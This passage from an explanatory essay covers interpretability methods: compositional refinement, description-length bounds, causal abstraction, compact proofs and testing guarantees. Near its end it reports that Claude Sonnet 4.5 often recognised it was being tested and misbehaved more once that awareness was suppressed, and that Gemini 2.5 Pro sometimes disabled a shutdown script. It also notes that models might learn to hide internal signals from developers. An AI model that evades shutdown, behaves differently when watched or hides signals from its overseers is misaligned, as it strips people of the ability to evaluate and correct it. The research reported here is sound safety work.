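where *A* holds the eight severed weights. After the cut, only *By* remains. The two agree for every input exactly when *AF* = 0. The simplest way to meet this condition is for all eight weights to be 0, and they have to be if the shared box can produce every combination of its four outputs. Otherwise *A* may also contain nonzero weights, as long as they respond only to combinations that never occur. Under the strict, box-by-box definition of refinement even that isn't enough, and the eight weights must all be 0. Gauderis and colleagues say that the two paths look entangled in the diagram although the learned functions aren't, which suggests that this is the case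 they have in mind.

All the boxes are linear, so one box with 2 × 32 weights can replace both the shared box and the animal box. This shortens the description further, to 2 boxes, 5 wires and 128 weights, or 1,136 bits in total, but it omits a step that the original network carries out. The shortest description of a function may therefore be a poor description of how a particular network computes it, unless the analyst also requires the description's parts to match the network's.

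### What compression guarantees

In the abstract of their conference paper, Gauderis and colleagues say that they prove a criterion under which "syntactic compression theoretically guarantees more concise, human-aligned explanations". The proof behind it has two steps. They require an explanation based on the model's parts to agree with one based on its function, so one can obtain the explanation by applying the interpretation to the function. The explanation then takes at most as many bits as the function and the interpretation together. And describing the function takes at most as many bits as describing the wiring and the parts. It follows that

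$$\text{shortest explanation} \le \text{wiring} + \text{parts} + \text{interpretation}.$$

Compression lowers the right-hand side, which is an upper limit on the length of the explanation's shortest description. But an exact refinement doesn't change the function, and the criterion keeps the same method of interpretation, so the explanation on the left stays the same. If its shortest description took 300 bits for the entangled classifier, it still takes 300 bits for the refined one. An approximate refinement changes the function slightly, so the shortest explanation could become shorter or longer.

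What does get shorter is one particular account of the model, the one that goes through its parts. This is still useful, since people need some account to read and nobody knows the shortest one. The parsimony criterion says when the total length of this account falls:

$$\text{bits saved on representation} \ge \text{bits added to interpretation}.$$

This follows from adding up the bits. In the example, the refinement saves 80 bits on representation, so it helps as long as interpreting the new parts takes at most 80 more bits. Gauderis and colleagues say that separating the two paths doesn't make them harder to interpret. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it, and they describe interpretation complexity as subjective.

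To guarantee that every compression meets the criterion without having to measure it, Gauderis and colleagues propose choosing a code in which a shorter representation is never harder to interpret. They call such a code comonotonic. The guarantee holds only because the choice of code already assumes this link between length and interpretability. An analyst would still need to know that the chosen code has this property, and they note that their own code of 8 and 16 bits doesn't.

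The hope for such a code rests on a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, the weak principle of explanatory optimism, which is roughly that if an intelligent system has implicit knowledge of how things work, people can understand most of its important behaviour. If this is true, codes that favour sparse or hierarchical parts may also favour parts that make sense to people. Gauderis and colleagues stress that none of their formal results, including the inequalities, depends on the conjecture. If it is false, though, compressing a model might not make it easier to understand.

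A similar gap exists for wiring. Gauderis and colleagues cite a theorem that every function a computer can calculate efficiently splits into a manageable number of small pieces, each with only a few inputs. A compact diagram of the function therefore exists, but a particular trained network may compute the function in some other way, and "manageable" can still mean far too many pieces for a person to read.

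The experiments give the conjecture some support. People could make sense of 41 of the 50 transcoder features, and the sparse circuit for quotation marks is easy to follow. However, Gao and colleagues warn that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply.

Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of a shorter description that is harder to understand. In a toy network with 64 separate circuits, only one of which is active at a time, each group of eight circuits can merge into a single part of the same simple form. This leaves 8 parts instead of 64, but each does eight unrelated jobs. Penalising only the number of parts in use does not favour keeping the circuits separate. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in some of their own decompositions, where single parts seemed to handle two unrelated computations. They therefore added a penalty for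 parts that are active too often, though they say they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

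## Whether compositional behaviour shows compositional inner workings

Compositional behaviour doesn't prove that a model has compositional inner workings, a point known as the lookup-table objection. For example, clock models P and Q give the same answers to every sentence in Q's lookup table, but only P works out its answers from the parts of each sentence.

The objection gets weaker as the number of sentences grows. A table of all clock sentences of up to 20 words needs about 5.2 billion rows. If a model with a few thousand stored numbers answers all of them correctly, it can't be storing the rows, so it must rely on some regularity in the language. But that regularity may differ from the one in the diagram. One can also get the answer by adding up all the steps and jumps, counting each as negative if an odd number of "mirrors" comes after it. For "jump step mirror", this gives −2 − 1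 = −3, which is 1 modulo 4. P gets the same answer by moving the hand to 2, then 3, then 1. A model that adds signed numbers is small and correct for sentences of any length, but it never computes the hand's position just before "mirror".

Wrong answers also don't settle whether a system's inner workings are compositional. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) gives the example of a system that represents colour and shape separately and then combines them. Such a system may still label a blue circle red if it starts with a very low probability for blue.

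### Two explanations that must agree

Looking inside a model can also mislead an analyst, because the labels on the parts may not match what the parts do. For example, someone reading model R's diagram would say that "mirror" swaps left and right, but it does nothing. Duneau found a similar mismatch in the bAbI model, where most of the boxes for movement verbs had almost no effect.

Gauderis and colleagues therefore require two interpretations to agree. One, *I_S*, reads an explanation off the structure by assigning human-readable meanings to the parts of the diagram. The other, *I_C*, starts from the functions that the parts compute. The condition is

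$$I_S = I_C \circ g,$$

where *g* is the component map. In words, explaining a part from its place in the diagram must give the same result as first finding its function and then explaining that function. In R, *I_S* says that "mirror" swaps left and right. But *g* gives "mirror" the function *p* ↦ *p*, which *I_C* explains as leaving the hand where it is, so R fails the condition.

*I_S* and *I_C* each correct a fault in the other. Without *I_S*, the explanation describes what a model does but not how, so P and Q get the same explanation. *I_C* is needed to check the labels, because otherwise an analyst could explain R's "mirror" box and a bare wire differently even though they have the same function.

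The condition doesn't fully answer the lookup-table objection. An analyst can draw Q as one large box labelled "gives the final position of the hand", and the two interpretations will agree. The condition only stops the analyst from crediting Q with separate parts for "step" and "mirror", since Q has no boxes with those functions. It also allows empty explanations, such as describing a part as "a mathematical function", which Gauderis and colleagues point out is valid but trivial.

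### Three kinds of faithfulness

To exclude empty explanations, Gauderis and colleagues also require faithfulness, which comes in three kinds. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, a notion they take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, if its intermediate steps also closely match the model's internal states on a given range of inputs. Compositional faithfulness, as before, concerns the function of each part.

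One explanation is that "the hand starts at 0 and each word moves it according to the rules of the clock". The table shows tests of this explanation on P, on Q, and on R with its earlier training sentences, in which "mirror" acts only on a hand at 0.

| Faithfulness | P | Q | R on its training sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | yes | yes | yes |
| Explanatory | yes | no, as Q has no intermediate positions | yes |
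| Compositional | yes | no, as Q has no parts for single words | no, as "mirror" is wrong at 1 and 3 |

On those sentences, R passes through exactly the positions the explanation predicts. The error appears only if someone gives the "mirror" box a hand at 1. Gauderis and colleagues let the analyst choose which inputs to compare the functions on, so even a test of compositional faithfulness would miss the error if the analyst used only positions that occur in training. They note that including interventions, which force a part into states it might not otherwise reach, makes the explanation causally faithful.

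### Searching for one subnetwork per rule

Lepori and colleagues looked for compositional structure inside trained networks. They call a network structurally compositional if it splits a task into subroutines and carries out each one in a separate part of its weights. The alternative is to compare each input with stored templates, which is closer to what Q does.

In one task, a network sees four images, each containing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touching it. The fourth breaks this rule. The experiment had four steps:

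1. Train the network on the task. All the networks reached over 99% accuracy.
2. Freeze the weights and search for a small subset that can judge "inside" while ignoring "touching".
3. Test this subnetwork on cases where the odd image breaks only the "inside" part of the rule, and on cases where it breaks only the "touching" part.
4. Delete the subnetwork from the full network and repeat both tests.

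If the network is structurally compositional, the subnetwork should do better on the "inside" cases, and the network left after the deletion should do better on the "touching" cases. If the network has stored only the combination, neither should do better on one set of cases than on the other.

The researchers used three rules, each combining two of "inside", "touching" and the number of shapes, and trained three networks for each of three image architectures. They also tested a small language model, BERT-Small, on grammatical agreement, such as whether a singular subject has a singular verb. They found substantial evidence that many models carry out subroutines in separate subnetworks, although most didn't separate them perfectly. Language models pretrained on general text had a more consistently compositional structure.

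The search in step 2 could in principle build an "inside" detector from weights that the network normally uses for something else. Step 4 guards against this by measuring what the full network loses, but it doesn't show how the network combines the two judgements.

### Is the intermediate answer there?

A person looking for an author's year of birth, given only the title of a book, would normally identify the author first. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested whether language models also compute such intermediate results. It used 18 two-step tasks, such as finding a word's antonym and then translating it, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. Each prompt had ten solved examples that showed only the input and the final answer.

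They first measured the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks. The table shows results for other models on four of the tasks.

| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
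| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may have smaller gaps.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked inside the smaller models in cases where the models got both steps and the final answer right. They used the logit lens, a method that converts a model's internal state at each layer into a ranking of words, as if the model had to answer at that point. The author's name scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The highest score across the layers indicates how clearly the intermediate answer appears.

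In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, 82% of these cases scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate answer was usually either clearly visible or almost absent. In four other models, this share was between 77% and 85%. Whether the intermediate answer was visible depended heavily on the task. When the Llama model translated antonyms into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in nearly every case. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, there was almost never any sign of the director.

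Accuracy was a poor guide to which of these happened, explaining only 22% of the variation across tasks in how clearly the intermediate answer appeared (*r*² = 0.22). For some tasks, adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's representation of the input gave roughly its representation of the final answer. The better this worked, the less often the intermediate answer appeared, and this relationship was stronger than the one with accuracy (*r*² = 0.65). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that models treat tasks where it works well as a single basic step, much as people may learn an idiom whole.

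The logit lens can detect an intermediate answer only if the model stores it in a form close to its output vocabulary. Failing to find an intermediate answer is therefore weaker evidence than finding one. A different decoding method produced similar patterns, but the link with the shortcut was weaker (*r*² = 0.30).

A visible trace may also play no part in the answer. To check this, the researchers took the internal state in which an antonym was most visible during an English-to-German case and inserted it into an English-to-Spanish case with a different word. If the model uses the antonym in that state, the output should move towards the Spanish translation of the inserted antonym. On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, while that of the predicted answer rose by 0.20. The score of the inserted antonym's German translation rose by 0.24, so the state also carried something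 specific to German. This supports the view that the model uses the antonym, but the insertion disrupted the original answer much more than it produced the predicted one. The effects were smaller for questions about companies. For arithmetic, the main increase was in the final answer to the problem the state came from, so the state may have contained that answer instead of an intermediate one.

Earlier studies found more signs of step-by-step processing. According to Khandelwal and Pavlick, Yang and colleagues (2025) consistently found traces of the intermediate answer across their tasks, and Biran and colleagues (2024) found that models complete the two steps in different layers and at different positions in the text. But the tasks differed, and some earlier prompts named both steps, for example by asking for the mother of the singer of a song, which may encourage a model to take the steps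 one at a time.

### Swapping internal states between runs

Causal abstraction is a general way to test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, based on inserting a state from one run into another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm.

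Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- *B*₁ records whether the first pair matches;
- *B*₂ records whether the second pair matches;
- the answer is yes if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is yes. We now take the value of *B*₁ from another run, in which the first pair doesn't match, and leave everything else alone. The algorithm now answers no. If the network implements this algorithm, then swapping the corresponding part of its internal state must change its answer in the same way. Formally, the requirement is

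$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

*L* is the network and *H* is the algorithm. The intervention *i* changes the network, and ω(*i*) is the matching change to the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's internal states into values of the algorithm's variables.

In a small hand-built network, two neurons together represent *B*₁. One computes ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁), so they are equal exactly when the first two inputs are. Neurons in trained networks rarely match an algorithm's variables this clearly. Geiger and colleagues report that, for a network trained on this task, researchers couldn't find sets of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the space of activations in a hidden layer, which replaces the neurons with new variables that are weighted sums of them.

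Researchers find such a rotation by training it on many swaps. They then measure its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new swaps for which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

### When the translation does the work

The result depends heavily on which translations the analyst allows. In the earlier clock model whose wire carries a list of words, let τ translate each list into the position it leads to. If we replace the list "jump" with the list "step" just before the word "mirror", the model looks up "step mirror" and answers 3. P also answers 3 if we change its position from 2 to 1 there. The two agree on every such swap that stays within the table, so the list model passes the test although it does no arithmetic on positions. That arithmetic is done by τ, which needs an entry for every list.

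Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind. With unrestricted translations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, provided that

- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- different inputs lead to different internal states in every layer;
- every layer has some internal state that leads to each possible output;
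- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

The second condition ensures that each internal state contains all the information about the input, so a translation can extract any variable from it. The third ensures that, after a swap, there is always some state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such translations. On the task with two pairs, a linear translation matched the algorithm much less well in the network's third layer than in earlier layers, which would suggest that the variables are hard to access there. With a flexible non-linear translation, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible translation reached over 80% accuracy even on networks with random, untrained weights.

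They also tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm determines the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the right one. Of the four model sizes tested, only the two largest learned the task. With a non-linear translation, the algorithm perfectly matched randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so this result goes beyond it.

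The match failed for an algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear translation wasn't powerful enough in this case.

### Restricting the translation

An obvious reply is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones. The Pythia experiments give this some support, since the linear match improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible translation matched at every stage. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear translation sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, so the translation may have learned part of the task itself. Some networks also store information non-linearly, which a linear translation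 could miss.

Geiger and colleagues accept that the choice of permitted translations matters. They describe a circuit that computes whether the first pair of objects matches and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in one step. It never computes whether the second pair matches, but one can recover that value by checking whether the two values it does compute are equal. A translation therefore exists under which the circuit matches the step-by-step algorithm, but whether the circuit implements that algorithm is debatable. Geiger and colleagues argue that the answer should depend on what people want from a computational explanation, and that considering generalisation and prediction is the most useful way to find it.

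When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. A translation that works only for familiar names is much like a lookup table. However, the translations in their other experiments worked on new test data, so testing for generalisation doesn't catch every case.

Limiting translations to linear ones may not be safe either. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that linear translations can link causally unrelated features of a network and so imitate a variable the analyst has proposed. A more flexible translation could, for example, make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. *Parasite Features* adds that such a finding doesn't show the proposed variable is absent, since the model may still represent it non-linearly.

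Locating an algorithm's variables within a network is also a problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several translations between the same network and the same algorithm can be valid. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each variable is.

Another possible remedy is to penalise complex translations. The interpretation cost that Gauderis and colleagues include in their description length could do this, and would penalise the list model's long table of positions. But they treat this cost as subjective, and Sutter and colleagues point out that earlier research on decoding information from networks never settled how to trade accuracy against complexity. Gauderis and colleagues also note that causal abstraction must start from a proposed algorithm,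 and they suggest first using their own method to find simple parts that could supply one.

### Matching part by part

Causal abstraction usually compares the results of whole runs, with or without interventions. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the things being compared queries. An example of a query on the clock is "What is the final position if we set the hand to 3 after the second word?" They also define a stronger, component-level version, in which each part *c* of the algorithm has its own counterpart π(*c*), a diagram of parts in the network, such that

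$$c \circ \tau = \tau \circ \pi(c).$$

Translating the network's state into the algorithm's terms and then applying a part of the algorithm must give the same result as applying the network's counterpart of that part and then translating. Lorenz and Tull believe this condition is new for causal models, and they prove which ways of grouping a network's variables satisfy it. They leave open how often typical examples of causal abstraction satisfy it.

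The list model passes this test too. Translating a list into a position and then reflecting the position gives the same result as adding "mirror" to the list and then translating it. So matching part by part doesn't remove the need to restrict τ.

In the strict version, τ changes nothing, so each part of the algorithm must equal its counterpart exactly. The list model fails this version because its wire carries lists instead of positions. Gauderis and colleagues say their notion of refinement corresponds to the strict version. But an ordinary trained network would usually fail it too if the algorithm's variables take simple values such as "match" and "no match", because the network's internal states are long lists of numbers.

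### Defining interpretability by symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from the person who has to understand the model. They propose four conditions, which they call symmetries because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation:

- **Inference equivariance:** the user can correctly predict the model's outputs. Translating an input into the user's terms and applying the user's mental model must give the same result as running the model and translating its output.
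- **Information invariance:** the model keeps only the information that matters for the task.
- **Concept-closure invariance:** the model's variables mean the same as the user's concepts. If the model has a variable for "red", it must pick out the things that the user calls red.
- **Structural invariance:** the model belongs to a class of models that the user can reason about.

Barbiero and colleagues say that predicting outputs is essential but not enough. Someone who knows the rules of the clock can predict every answer in Q's table without understanding how Q works. Checking every prediction is also impractical, since a table covering all black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would have 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. The second condition is meant to shrink that table.

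Under structural invariance, whether a model is interpretable depends on the user. In one example, a model's output depends on whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A student who can reason only with weighted sums can't reproduce this model, but a researcher who can also reason with piecewise linear functions can. The model is therefore interpretable only to the researcher.

This standard excludes a lot of current work. Barbiero and colleagues reject sparse autoencoders, for example, when an unrestricted deep network connects the concepts to the task, because the user doesn't know what kinds of function that network may compute. Gauderis and colleagues reply that the four conditions are useful for designing interpretable models but hard to apply to existing networks, which aren't guaranteed to satisfy them. They prefer to treat interpretability as a matter of degree. Barbiero and colleagues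 only hypothesise that four symmetries are enough, and they allow for adding others if researchers identify properties that the four don't cover.

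## What each approach costs and what it guarantees

An analyst can rely on semantic compositionality, which uses only a model's answers, or on syntactic compositionality, which uses explicit parts. The table compares the two on five practical points.

| | Semantic approach | Syntactic approach |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | outputs only | weights, or a model built from labelled parts |
| Work needed | choosing a syntax and writing test sentences | finding the parts and checking them against the model |
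| Reach beyond tested inputs | the whole compositional closure if the assumption holds and the tests determine every part, otherwise none | everything the parts can handle, less whatever the approximations lose |
| Locating and repairing a fault | shows which kinds of input go wrong | can show which part is wrong, so that one change corrects many answers |
| Typical way of failing | the assumption is false and the tests don't reveal it | the parts are inaccurate, mislabelled or too numerous to read |

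In the clock example, access to a model's parts can make it much easier to repair. Model R gets 343 of the 1,092 sentences in Q's table wrong, all because its "mirror" leaves the hand where it is. Someone with access to R's stored maps can change two entries, so that "mirror" sends 1 to 3 and 3 to 1. R then answers all 343 sentences correctly, and all longer sentences too. If a table like Q contained R's answers, fixing them would take 343 separate corrections. Someone who saw only R's answers might work out that "mirror" was at fault, but couldn't change it.

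Repairs to trained networks are riskier, because a part may have other functions and changing it can cause new errors. But inaccurate parts are usually easier to detect than a false assumption, because an analyst can run the parts in place of the original model and measure how much performance drops.

### What plain testing buys

Testing provides some assurance even without assumptions about structure. Suppose a model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, and a tester draws *N* of them independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

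$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

After n tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly). That limit is about 1% after 300 tests and 0.1% after 3,000. At a failure rate of up to 0.1%, a service that handles a million requests a month could still make up to 1,000 mistakes a month.

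The calculation works for any model and any task, but only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. For example, one version of Q answers 0 to every sentence of more than six words. A tester who draws 3,000 sentences from Q's table will find no failures and correctly conclude that the failure rate on sentences from the table is below 0.1%, but the model is wrong on about three quarters of longer sentences.

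Random testing is also a slow way to find rare errors. If exactly one of the 1,092 rows is wrong, it takes about 3,270 random draws to have a 95% chance of drawing it, so checking every row is quicker. Sentences that developers used to train the model, or to choose between versions of it, don't count towards *N*.

### What an assumed structure adds

If every clock word must be one of the eight symmetries, the answers to six well-chosen sentences determine the answers to all the others. Without that assumption, correct answers to six random sentences would show only that the failure rate is below about 39%.

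The assumption also helps with sentences that nobody has chosen carefully. Suppose developers train a model until it gets *N* random sentences right. The 3/*N* rule doesn't apply, because training fitted the model to those very sentences. But suppose the model must be one of *M* candidates. A candidate with failure rate *p* gets all *N* sentences right with probability at most *e*^(−*pN*), so the chance that any candidate at least that bad does so is at most *M* times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

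$$p \approx \frac{\ln M + 3}{N}.$$

With four positions on the wire there are 4¹³ component maps, so the limit is about 21/*N*, or 1% with 2,100 training sentences. If the model could be any table, *M* would be 4¹⁰⁹², and the limit wouldn't fall below 100% until *N* passed about 1,517. This gain requires only that a suitable component map exists, not that anyone finds it.

The limit still applies only to sentences drawn from the same distribution as the training sentences. The tester can extend it to other sentences only if the training sentences determine how every part acts, a condition R's training set didn't meet.

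If the assumption is false, none of these guarantees hold. The extended version of Q passes the earlier twelve-sentence test but is wrong on most long sentences.

Duneau describes semantic compositionality as the "sweet-spot" for models such as neural networks, whose parts may be very hard to find. It saves the work of finding them, but then something else has to support the belief that the parts exist and are reasonably simple. A known limit on the model's memory could provide that support. Duneau also suggests using a model with known parts to establish the compositionality of another, but comparing the two models' answers is itself a finite test.

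Without such support, semantic compositionality is mainly useful for choosing better tests. The tests of Hupkes and colleagues, for example, exposed failures that good overall accuracy had hidden.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how far knowledge of a network's parts can shorten a proof about its accuracy, and what the shorter proof loses. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model saw less than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs in training. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

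A proof here consists of a calculation on the model's weights and a general argument that the resulting number never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The researchers measured a proof's length by how much arithmetic the calculation takes.

They first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies whatever it gives weight to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 gets only about 53% of the weight, but it would get nearly all of the weight if the other numbers were much smaller. The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output hardly matter.

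They then tried 102 ways of turning this knowledge into proofs. The table shows a selection, with accuracies averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Same, with the attention weights simplified | 4 million | 67.5% |
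| Same, with the direct path simplified too | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Same, with the cheapest check on both simplifications | 2 million | 28.3% |

The proof with three numbers relies on the fact that these transformers are right on an input if they are right on all of a certain set of variants. Each variant keeps the input's largest and last numbers and fills the remaining places using only those two numbers and at most one other from the input. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor of about four million and lowers the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points.

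The shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by grouping all sufficiently small numbers together and assuming the worst case for them. They count the model as wrong when another number is too close to the largest.

They also look for the worst case of each part separately, which can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but the first part's minimum is 0 and the second's is −10, so adding the minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues reduced this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the worst case. For the proof with two numbers, this raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

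Approximation errors caused a similar problem. One direction, which represents the size of a number, almost entirely describes the matrix that determines the attention weights. This component is about 620 times larger than the next, so keeping only that direction gives a small error. But the matrix is a product of several others, and multiplying them out takes a lot of the arithmetic the researchers wanted to avoid. When they approximated each of those matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed essentially nothing. This is the error accumulation described earlier, occurring within a single attention head.

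In practice the errors mostly don't build up like this, but proving this requires explaining why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand. Better explanations did help: among proofs of the same kind, the bounds were tighter for models whose attention was closer to one direction, though the correlation was moderate (*r*² = 0.41 where it was clearest).

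Knowing the parts pays off more as inputs get longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computing as training GPT-3. The proof with three numbers took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% on average. Sampling put the true accuracy at about 99.5%. Testing from outside thus gave the higher figure, but only as an estimate for inputs drawn at random. The proof covers every valid input. It also divides the inputs into groups with a bound for each, so one can calculate a guarantee for a different mix of inputs without testing again. (The proofs treat the weights as exact real numbers and leave rounding errors for future work.)

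### Later proofs and larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to the MLP of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers knew what this MLP computed but had confirmed it only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 neurons approximate an integral. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle, and the rectangles add up to roughly the area under a curve. The widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve limit the error, so the researchers could bound it without trying every pair of numbers. Their standard was lenient, since they counted a bound as meaningful if the error was smaller than the quantity being approximated.

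People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes generating them from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof would add up the errors layer by layer. On a 33-million-parameter language model, the errors were too large for a meaningful guarantee about the whole model, but the bounds within a single MLP layer were meaningful.

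Some of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. By penalising this during training, the researchers raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. Raising the share further made the reconstruction worse.

Compact proofs can also be used to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this because a more accurate explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* cites supporting evidence from Wu and colleagues, who found that a more detailed explanation of networks trained on algebraic operations gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length. So far, though, the method has guaranteed the accuracy of whole models only for very small networks on simple tasks.

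### How far to pursue full decomposition

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth trying to break large models down completely into their parts. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from that goal. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on tasks with a clear result.

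The best argument for this change is the team's own experience. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and improved their reconstruction scores, but didn't know how much a somewhat lower error mattered. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda (2025) said practical tasks were much more informative. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a concept the researchers already had in mind.

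In the main example, Anthropic's tests found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the rate of misbehaviour then rose to about 8%.

The 3/*N* rule would also mislead here. However many tests the model passed, they weren't like ordinary use, because the model could tell the two apart. The researchers needed access to the model's activations to discover the extent of the problem, but not a full set of parts.

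In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) argues that researchers should keep aiming for full understanding. He argues that a model's behaviour sometimes can't settle important questions, such as whether the model is hiding its aims. He compares outside experiments to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which can expose several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

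As evidence of progress, he cites a well-known 2022 circuit that involved over two dozen attention heads and left the MLPs unexplained. His team's weight-sparse models perform tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team trained those models specially. He acknowledges that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest measures of interpretability and that full understanding may be impossible.

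One commenter on Leo Gao's post objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The commenter asked how research that settles for less than certainty differs from the pragmatic kind. Another commenter replied that the two differ in how much they could eventually achieve. Developers who use a simple signal from inside a model to correct it may train the model to hide that signal, and a deeper understanding may be harder to evade.

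*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply to the DeepMind team, objects to how the pragmatic approach selects methods. Interpretability methods require the extra work of examining a model's internals, but they compete with methods that don't. If researchers keep only what scores best on a task, they may drop work that improves understanding without improving the score. The DeepMind post partly anticipates this objection by allowing tasks that test understanding itself. In one such task, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it.

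The compact proofs give each side some support. They show that knowledge of the parts can provide guarantees that sampling can't, as the ambitious side hopes. They also show that these guarantees weaken quickly when the knowledge is incomplete, and nobody has complete knowledge of a large model. That favours the pragmatic approach for urgent problems with today's models, but it is weaker evidence against long-term research, whose methods may improve.

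### A model behind an interface and a model to repair

Suppose a company uses a question-answering model without access to its weights. It can draw 3,000 of its own past requests at random and check the model's answers. If all are right, it can expect a failure rate below about 0.1% on similar requests. It can then use a syntax to write harder tests, such as longer stories or stories that put familiar people in unfamiliar places. If the model fails on some kind of request, the company can send those requests to a person. It has to test again when the provider changes the model or customers start asking different questions.

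Researchers can sometimes correct a fault by changing the prompt rather than the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down before it had finished a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied. An unclear instruction is fairly easy to correct this way, but an error in the model's weights may not be.

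Suppose developers need to correct Duneau's bAbI model because it says that Andrew is in the park when only Clara is. Because they have the model's boxes, they can remove sentences to find the shortest fragment that still causes the error, then look for the boxes that fail to keep Clara's location separate from Andrew's.

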